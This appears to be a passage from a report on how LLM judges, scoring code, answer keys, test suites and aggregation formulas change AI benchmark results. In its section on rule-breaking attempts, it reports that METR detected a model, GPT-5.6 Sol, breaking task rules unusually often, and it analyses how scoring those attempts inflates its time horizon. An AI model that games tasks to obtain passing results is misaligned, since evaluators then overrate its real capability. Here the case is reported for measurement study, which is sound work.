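*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied two older and smaller judges, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025. Each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

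These percentages aren't comparable with Ayyagari's. If 14% of runs disagree with the majority, two runs disagree with each other 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. And Yagubyan chose answers for their similar quality, which makes flips more likely.

An evaluator who needs a stable verdict on a single item can repeat the judgment and take the majority. In this dataset, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. For numerical scores, the evaluator can take the average instead. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that, in a small check on 30 responses, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical standard deviation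 of five repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01 points, but the five-score averages ranked the responses about equally well at both temperatures.

Rerunning a judge doesn't correct an error that it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Qwen chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

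### Yorke's Arena-Hard experiment

In October 2026 Yorke compared the effects of rerunning a judge and changing its instructions on the same outputs. She used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard and the stored answers of two models, GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline). Their published scores were nearly equal, so many prompts were close calls.

The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, run at temperature zero. It compared each pair of answers in both orders and chose one of five verdicts, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counts as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a win for the baseline, and zero as a tie. The overall score is the mean of these averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models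 are level.

Yorke varied three parts of the instructions. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first. The judge either explained its reasoning before the verdict or gave only the label. The prompt either did or did not describe the task as coding assistance. She ran each of the eight combinations twice, and the default a third time, all on the same day.

| Setup | Change in score from default | Outcomes that differ from default | Outcomes that change on the setup's own rerun | Excess |
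|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | | 21.2% | |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 points |
| Label only, accuracy first | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |
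| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 points |

The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, so a rerun typically moved the average by about one point. But any two of these runs disagreed on the outcome (win, loss or tie) for about 21.2% of the prompts. Only 26.4% of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

Asking for the label alone lowered the score by 4.09 points, mostly because the judge called more ties. Of all prompts, 31.4% became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched winner. The label-only instructions also leave out Arena-Hard's requests to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause. The label-only setup was much more repeatable than the default, but Yorke had no human labels to check whether it was more accurate.

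The accuracy-first criteria had the opposite effect, changing the score by only 0.49 points, with an interval that included zero, but changing 26.9% of the outcomes from the default. The coding description had a smaller effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly.

### Excess over test-retest disagreement

The 26.9% for the accuracy-first criteria includes changes that a rerun would have produced anyway. To remove them, Yorke subtracts the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups:

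excess = share of outcomes that differ between setups − (rerun disagreement of setup 1 + rerun disagreement of setup 2) / 2

For the accuracy-first criteria, this is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2, or about 6.7 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.1). About three quarters of the outcomes that seemed to depend on the criteria would have changed on a rerun. For the label-only setup, the same calculation gives 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 28.2 points.

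The formula has a simple meaning when there are only two outcomes and the runs are independent. If the candidate wins on a given prompt with probability *p* under the first setup and *q* under the second, one run of each setup will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same setup will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first setup and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two same-setup probabilities from the probability that the different setups disagree leaves (*p* − *q*)².

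So the excess is zero if the new instructions don't affect the probabilities, but it can also be very small when they change the score a lot. If new instructions lowered the candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on every prompt, its win rate would fall by 10 points but the excess would be only 1 point. An evaluator who looked only at the excess would miss this drop, just as one who looked only at the average would miss the effect of the accuracy-first criteria.

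### Why the average hides the changes

Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes nearly cancelled in the average. Random changes cancel more completely in a larger sample. With 50,000 similar prompts, the average would typically move about a tenth as much on a rerun, but about 21% of the outcomes would still change.

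The outcome also changed more often when the judge had little or no preference. Yorke used the third default run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted the changes between the other two runs. The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts that were ties in the third run, but on only about 5% of those with the strongest preferences. It takes a smaller shift in the verdict to turn a tie into a win than to undo a strong preference. The win switched from one model to the other between the first and second runs on only 2.0% of the prompts.

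Part of the 21.2% comes from Yorke's definition of a win. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers the candidate in the other, the average is 0.5, which counts as a win. Treating these cases as ties lowers the disagreement to 19.3%. The gap between this figure and Ayyagari's much lower flip rates is probably due more to how close the two models are, and each of Yorke's outcomes also depends on two verdicts instead of one.

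In May 2026, Yorke tried two other judges, running each once with the default instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than an August rerun of GPT-4.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of the outcomes. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near-agreement, was 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude. It is more useful to compare these values with 0.76, the kappa between unchanged runs of GPT-4.1, than with a perfect 1. The settings also differed, since Gemini ran without its internal reasoning and Claude had a lower limit on output length.

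A one-point change in the average can still change a model's rank when scores are close. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own scoring method to rank GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models with published judgments. Its rank moved from 11th to 7th and back to 11th across the three unchanged runs because several nearby models were within about two points of each other.

The effect on single verdicts can be worse. One prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both models' code. The candidate's program failed all three examples, and the baseline's passed them all. The default judge gave the candidate a decisive win in May, then reversed the verdict in August under the same setup.

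### Rewording the instructions

Most of Yorke's alternative instructions changed what the judge should value or write. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested instructions with the same meaning but different wording, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Each of 25 judges graded 880 items twice under each of two wordings. *JudgeSense* then subtracted the agreement between repeats of the same wording from the agreement between different wordings, which gives Yorke's excess with the sign reversed.

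| Task | Excess disagreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Coherence did worst largely because a judge's answers can vary in more ways with five possible ratings than with two options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Once they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, they could not establish an effect larger than 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, on the two tasks that involved choosing between texts.

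The results also include some judges from 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points of agreement on coherence, while the much older Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. But newer models weren't consistently more stable. The study included no OpenAI models, and the researchers didn't independently verify that the instructions in each pair were equivalent.

Random errors can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Called directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence ratings 99.8% of the time with the same wording and 79.2% with a different one, a gap of 20.6 points. When Haiku ran inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, these figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%, and the gap shrank to 12.4 points. For each item, the expected gap is the squared difference between the probabilities of a given verdict under the two wordings. If a new wording always reverses the verdict, the probabilities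 are 1 and 0 and the gap is 100 points. If random errors move the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, the gap falls to 25 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left judges out of a task's average if their repeat agreement on it was below 90%.

### Updating the judge

Providers retire their models, so repeating an old evaluation may require a newer version of the judge. During Ayyagari's study, the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini model before it could serve as a judge. Ayyagari also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The two judges ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, and the average MT-Bench score fell from 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5 to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6.

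Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which an update can change a judge's scores. They write the score of an output as:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* stands for the judge's assessments of the output on criteria such as soundness and novelty, *w* for the weight on each criterion, and *b* for a constant that makes the judge stricter or more lenient. The function *g* converts the total into a score on the scale. An update can change *b* (the origin), *w* (the order) or *g* (the resolution), and each change needs a different remedy. The scores below are invented.

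| What changed | Old scores of three outputs | New scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 4, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 9 | Calibrate: convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 5, 9 | Rescore everything with the new version, or keep the old one |
| Resolution | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 7, 7 | Withhold the new version |

Zhang and Yang tested updates of three open-weight judges on a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals. They also had each version score the pool twice, to measure how much the ranking changes without an update. The table compares rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

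| Update | Old version, rerun | New version, rerun | Old against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

Updating Qwen mainly made it more lenient, by a third of a standard deviation. The new version's ranking of the proposals agreed with the old version's only slightly less than a rerun's did.

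Gemma's average score barely changed, but no single correction can undo the update's effects because they go in opposite directions: the new version gave scores 0.80 standard deviations lower to the proposals human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 higher to those they had rated highest.

Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores no longer distinguished most of them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, so someone reading the comments might not have noticed a problem. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version did not have this problem when it graded code.

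### Testing a new version on anchor items

Zhang and Yang propose trying each new version on anchors, a small fixed set of items of known quality, before it grades anything that matters. Their set had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The evaluator grades the anchors several times with both versions and asks three questions in order:

1. Are more than half of the new scores identical, or is the gap between sound and flawed anchors below 0.30 standard deviations? If so, withhold the new version.
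2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a rerun? If so, rescore everything or keep the old version.
3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions? If so, calibrate.

About 24 anchors were enough for judges that were working properly, as long as the anchors included both sound and flawed items. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing data from the three open-weight updates, so the method's results on models they tried later are a fairer test.

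One of these was the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, still separated sound from flawed proposals clearly, and disagreed with the old version on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions. The recommendation was to calibrate. On 220 other proposals, the shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and the versions disagreed on 32.7% of decisions. Calibrating the old scores with a formula fitted to the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19.1%.

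However, this test used only the first and third questions. The two GPT versions' rankings of the anchors had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for reruns of the same version, so applying the second question would have led to rescoring. The Qwen update would also fail on the second question, even though Zhang and Yang treat it as mainly a change of origin. Almost any update will reorder a few items, so the second question needs a minimum difference or a confidence interval to distinguish harmless changes from serious ones.

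The updates didn't change the judges' severity in a consistent direction either. GPT-5.5 was stricter than its predecessor, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one it replaced in the test. A leaderboard that grades new systems with a new judge but keeps earlier systems' scores could therefore favour either the new systems or the earlier ones.

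### Which single verdicts to trust

Since reruns and rewordings mostly change the close calls, an evaluator can use them to find the verdicts that need a human check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score for the majority verdict of a jury that needs no human labels. It combines three warning signs:

- The jury as a whole has no clear preference between the two answers.
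- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- The verdict probabilities change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

The method expresses each sign as a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other unlabelled items, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *S*)]^(1/3)

*U*, *C* and *S* are the percentiles for the three signs, in the order listed. An item at the middle of the range on all three has a risk of 0.50. If one percentile rises to 0.90, the risk rises to 0.71. The third sign is useful when all the judges agree, because they may share a bias.

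On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best of four simpler methods lowered the error rate to 22.2%. On MMLU, the error rate fell from 23.0% to 6.2%. Even the low-risk half contains errors, so the risk score is a way to decide which items people should check first.

Current judges would probably have lower error rates than these. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and on LLMBar the majority vote of Ba and colleagues' five judges was right only 63% of the time, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90% in the audit by Yang and colleagues. The errors that remain with stronger judges may be ones that all the judges make confidently under every wording, which none of the three signs can detect.

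## Changing the scoring rule, the answer key or the test suite

Many benchmarks grade answers with ordinary code instead of an LLM judge. The results are usually repeatable, but they depend on how people wrote the answer key, which tests they chose and how they decided to handle unclear answers. Changing one of these choices can move a score more than most changes of judge do.

### Answers that the code can't read

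Even multiple-choice scores depend on two rules in the grading code. The parser looks for the chosen option in the model's text, and the fallback sets the score when the parser finds nothing. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, audited both rules in eight benchmarks for models that read images as well as text. They saved the answers of five open-weight models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and scored the same answers in different ways.

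| Fallback | Treatment of an answer with no readable option | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Closest option | The code picks the option with the most similar spelling, however weak the similarity | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
| Random option | The code picks an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Default option | The code assumes "yes" | POPE |
| Abstention | The answer counts as wrong | MathVision |

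The eighth benchmark, MathVista, also uses the closest option, but only after a language model has tried to extract the answer.

MMAD tests whether models can spot defects in industrial products. When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The scoring code marked this correct because its spelling was closer to "Yes" than to "No". A rule that treated the reply as an abstention would have marked it wrong.

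On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Llama 3.2 11B scored 74.1% when the scorer matched answers without a readable option to the closest option, and 52.2% when it counted them as abstentions. Pixtral 12B scored 65.6% and 44.4%. Llama gave no readable option on 37% of the questions and Pixtral on 29%, often because they described the picture instead. The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores didn't change. One of them, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 83.7%, which is 9.6 points above Llama with the closest-option rule and 31.5 points above it with abstention.

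The effect was smaller, at most about 10 points, on the other benchmarks that Hasan and Lwowski could reproduce cleanly. MMAD is unusual because many of its questions have only two options, and the closest-option rule tends to pick the one that is more often right. A random choice among four options earns far less undeserved credit. Changing only the fallback did not robustly change the ranking on any benchmark.

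To check what the models had answered, people read 110 of the unreadable MMAD answers without seeing the key or the scores. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of these answers and had given the correct one in 17%, usually in words. The closest-option rule marked 72% correct, while abstention marked none correct. Abstention was therefore closer to the 17% that the readers found, but it penalises models that answer in words or run out of space before they reach a letter.

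The closest-option rule can also penalise such models. On PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, the official code applies the rule to every answer, including those with a readable letter. It replaced a correct letter from Llama with a different option on 153 of 600 questions. In total, the rule lowered Llama's score by 19 points, although the same kind of matching had added 22 points on MMAD.

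Parsers cause similar problems. ScienceQA's parser accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", which is how the models usually wrote it. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and counted the remaining unreadable answers as wrong, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, and it moved from last place to fourth.

Models that follow the required format perfectly can still lose points. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL listed MMAD's options in its working before it chose one. It scored 78.4% when graded on the last letter in the text, as 11 of MMAD's 13 scoring scripts do, and 68.9% when graded on the first letter, as the other two do.

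One alternative is to ignore the model's text and take the option it assigns the highest probability. On OmniMedVQA, this made Llama choose A on 459 of 600 questions, though A was right on only 29%. Llama scored 16 points lower than under the closest-option rule. Extracting the answer with a language model worked better, reducing the effect of the fallback on MathVista from about 10 points to 0.9. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that every benchmark report the share of unreadable answers and the scores under at least two rules.

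Scoring short written answers depends even more on the code. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used an LLM judge to re-examine answers that the official scoring code had rejected. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in images, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of these answers, raising the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The ranking of four open-weight models changed on only two of the benchmarks studied, and each time two adjacent models swapped places. The scoring mistakes are a bigger problem for developers who want to learn from a model's errors, because the judge accepted nearly half of the answers that had been marked wrong for one model, InternVL3.

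### Faults in the scoring code

A benchmark's scoring code can also contain mistakes. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found one in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. For its tax questions, the code deleted the decimal point before reading the amount, so an answer of $259,487.13 became $25,948,713 and was marked wrong. After Xiao and Cai repaired the code, including its handling of answers that should be zero, three models went from 8 or 9 correct out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

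The original scores also gave almost no information about which model was best. The faulty code recognized only about a tenth of the answers that the repaired code marked correct, so any real difference between two models would have shrunk to about a tenth of its size. GPT6 Luna ranked first with the faulty code and last with the repaired code, but it was within four answers of both other models each time.

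Evaluators sometimes misuse a sound scoring function. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes such a case with τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. An agent passes only if it leaves a database in the right state. To determine that state, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, runs a reference solution, and leaves the result in place. Chen's evaluation software called the function again after each session. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so the check passed almost regardless of what the agent had done.

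Chen corrected the scores by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. Over 4,320 sessions, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, enough to change which agent scored highest.

### Corrected answer keys

Grading code that works correctly will still fail correct answers if the answer key is wrong. The tax questions in RuleArena, another benchmark that Xiao and Cai audited, ask how much a person owes or should get back. On one line of the tax form, the filer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result. The program that generated the answer key left this step out. In one case the subtraction gave −$1,090, and the key listed a refund of $387 when the person actually owed $703.

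Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. The models' saved responses then scored as follows.

| Model | Original key | Corrected key | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 80.3% | 87.0% | 20 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 69.7% | 74.7% | 16 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.0% | 73.3% | 25 | 0 |

The ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3, while Luna's lead over Haiku grew from 10.7 to 12.3. The faulty key had lowered Gemma's score the most because Gemma had most often reached the right amount on the affected questions. In 48 of the 61 newly accepted responses, the model had explicitly applied the step that the key omitted. The one newly rejected response contained errors that happened to cancel out, so its answer had matched the old key.

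Even with good corrections, an analyst has to decide what to do with the old answers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that earlier image classifiers got wrong. A correct prediction counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so selecting for failures also selects mislabelled pictures. About 32% of the ImageNet-Hard pictures taken from the standard ImageNet set had no correct label.

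Guo then rescored 103 classifiers using labels from people who had re-examined the pictures. Accepting either the old or the new labels raised the best classifier's accuracy by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels raised it by 1.0 point, and the interval included zero. This second comparison left out the 13% of pictures that showed none of ImageNet's categories. When only the new labels counted, the classifier gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched a wrong label. The 8-point gain therefore came largely from correcting the label errors that had lowered the classifier's score without correcting those that had raised it.

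The rankings before and after the stricter correction were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93. The correction had more effect on whether models seemed to do better on difficult pictures than their ordinary accuracy would predict. On the whole of ImageNet-Hard, 22 models trained on images and text went from 3.7 points worse than predicted to 2.1 points better. However, many of those corrections came from LLM judges, and on the half with human labels the models still did worse than predicted.

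An analyst can re-grade saved outputs only if the questions haven't changed. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports much larger effects than these for 16 systems that translate questions into database queries. After corrections to part of the BIRD benchmark, the systems moved five places in the ranking on average, and as many as nine. But the researchers ran every system again on the corrected version, so some of the movement may come from new outputs.

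### Stronger tests for the same code

In programming benchmarks, a test suite replaces the answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. An agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) and succeeds if the tests pass. The project's developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests can miss faults in a different fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for these gaps by having a language model write plausible but faulty patches, then adding tests to catch the ones that passed the original tests. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before using it. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without making the conversion.

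The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the top 30 agents' 11,041 previously passing patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The second-place agent dropped less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and took the lead. The rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82.

Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had already passed, so scores could only fall in this experiment. Correct patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected still counted as failures. New tests can also be wrong. A manual check showed that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks rejected valid solutions that differed from the developers' own, and the researchers repaired those tests before computing the final scores.

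*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, had a much smaller effect. When Yu and colleagues applied its tests to the same 30 agents, the average score fell by only 0.7 points, but 24 of the agents changed position. The rank correlation was 0.98, so most moved only slightly, past agents with almost the same score. Counting how many agents change position can therefore make a leaderboard look much less stable than it is.

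Benchmarks often contain both tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, and others pass incomplete work. An evaluator could fix both faults by running better tests on saved patches. But other tasks have instructions that are misleading or leave out a requirement, so the agents would have to attempt a corrected version.

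### Expert review of the same code

A project may reject a patch even if it passes every test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 SWE-bench Verified patches by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers weren't told which patches were written by AI.

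Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Approval rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average after this adjustment, compared with 35 points before it. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

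METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers' decisions, partly because its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. The exact order is uncertain because the tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for precise estimates. METR is confident only that the tests give much longer horizons than the maintainers' decisions do.

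The agents could not revise their patches after a review, as human developers usually can, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Combining task results into one score

A benchmark needs a formula to combine a system's results across tasks, even if everyone agrees on the result for each task. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether agents can make existing software run faster, and both compare the agent's patch with an expert's. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied each benchmark's formula to the other's published results.

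GSO's score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. For each task it divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio *r*, then takes the harmonic mean over all *N* tasks:

score = *N* / sum of [1 / max(*r*, 0.001)]

On SWE-fficiency, an agent that matches the expert on all 498 tasks scores 1. If it matches the expert on 497 tasks but has a ratio of 0.001 on the last, the reciprocals of its ratios sum to 497 + 1,000, and its score falls to 0.33. GSO's formula would give the same agent 99.8%.

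SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as no speedup, so the penalty for failing depends on how much the expert sped up the program. A failure adds 2 to the sum used to calculate the agent's score if the expert doubled the program's speed, and 500 if the expert made it 500 times faster. A larger sum means a lower score. In the published results, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first with a score of 0.225, and a single task made up a third of its sum. If it had matched the expert on that task, it would have scored about 0.34.

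Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, which gives 28 pairs to compare.

| Formula | Rank correlation between the two benchmarks | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own | 0.452 | 9 of 28 |
| GSO's for both | 0.762 | 6 of 28 |
| SWE-fficiency's for both | 0.238 | 11 of 28 |

Part of the disagreement between the leaderboards therefore comes from their formulas, but using the same formula for both doesn't always bring the rankings closer. With SWE-fficiency's formula, each ranking depends heavily on a few tasks, which differ between the benchmarks. Eight agents are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

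The table compares two benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much a change of formula affects a single set of results. Chen and colleagues tested this by raising the minimum ratio in SWE-fficiency's formula from 0.001 to 0.5, which limits how much any one task can lower a score. Eight of the 28 pairs of models switched order. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third place to first, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. The researchers don't claim that 0.5 is the right minimum, but the official 0.001 is also a choice.

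### Attempts that break the rules

A scoring rule must also specify how to score attempts in which a system breaks the rules of the task. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected such attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how these attempts were scored.

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
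|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

With an ordinary average, discarding attempts that break the rules always gives a score between the one from counting them as failures and the one from counting them as successes. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts, passes 60 and fails 20 within the rules, and breaks the rules on the other 20. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts those 20 as failures, 75% if the evaluator discards them, and 80% if the evaluator counts them as successes.

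The 75% may describe an easier benchmark. If most of the 20 discarded attempts were on the longest tasks, the remaining 80 are mostly on shorter ones. A system that followed the rules would keep its results on the long tasks, so the two scores would cover different mixes of tasks. Time horizons are especially sensitive to this because they depend on where success starts to fall as tasks get longer. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

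Evaluators can also discard items by accident. The official code for ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark, skips questions with no recorded answer. Xiao and Cai found that skipping them raised Gemma 4's score from 47.2% to 58.0%.

### Same property or different property

When two scoring rules disagree, the analyst needs to know whether they are meant to measure the same property. One test is whether they would always agree if both worked without error. If so, the disagreement is due to a mistake, and evidence can show which rule is wrong. Anyone can see that LegalBench's code parsed $259,487.13 incorrectly, or check RuleArena's key against the tax form. The analyst should then report the corrected score as the result and include the old one only to show the size of the error.

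GSO's and SWE-fficiency's formulas would give different results even if every measurement were perfect. Someone who reviews an agent's work before using it may care most about how often the agent matches an expert, while someone who runs its code unattended may care more about rare, severe failures. More data can't show which formula is right, so an analyst who doesn't know the reader's purpose should report both results.

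The three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol also measure different things, so the range from 11 to 270 hours is not a margin of error around a single quantity. Counting rule-breaking attempts as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting them as successes measures how often it gets a passing result by any means. Discarding them is meant to estimate what it would achieve if it never broke the rules, assuming the remaining tasks are representative.

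Expert review often mixes the two kinds of disagreement. If a maintainer rejects a patch because it doesn't fix the problem, the tests missed an error they should have caught. Rejection for poor style doesn't show a fault in the tests, because they don't measure style. Reviewers can separate these cases by grading each property on its own. Those in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, gave separate pass or fail marks for core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting and other aspects of quality. An analyst can compare the functionality marks with the test results to check the tests' accuracy, and report the other marks separately.

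The right way to score unreadable multiple-choice answers depends on the claim being tested. If a factory's software needs a letter from the model, an answer in words is a failure and should be scored as an abstention. If the claim is that the model can recognize defects, a clear "No" should count as an answer. In both cases, "The object is a nail" should get no credit.

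## How subgroups can change a conclusion

Subgroup reanalysis keeps every item score and changes only how much each kind of item counts. If the items fall into groups that don't overlap, such as subjects or levels of difficulty, the overall effect is a weighted sum of the effects within the groups:

overall effect = *w*₁ × effect₁ + *w*₂ × effect₂ + …

Each weight *w* is a group's share of the items, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones.

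| | Easy (80 items) | Hard (20 items) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| System B | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| A minus B | +5 points | −30 points | −2 points |

The overall effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−30) = −2, so B leads by 2 points. That lead depends on the author's decision to make a fifth of the items hard. If the share of hard items is *h*, A's lead is 5 × (1 − *h*) − 30 × *h* = 5 − 35*h*, so A leads only when *h* is below one seventh (about 14%). A buyer whose work is one-tenth hard problems should expect A to lead by 1.5 points, and one whose work is one-third hard problems should expect B to lead by almost 7.

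A break-even share like this one seventh is useful even if nobody knows the right mix, because readers only need to know whether their own work falls above or below it. But the share is an estimate. Suppose A passes 8 easy items that B fails, and B passes 4 that A fails, while on the hard items these counts are 1 and 7. The paired 95% interval for A's lead on the easy items then runs from −3.4 to 13.4 points, so A may have no real lead there. In that case, B is at least as good with any mix.

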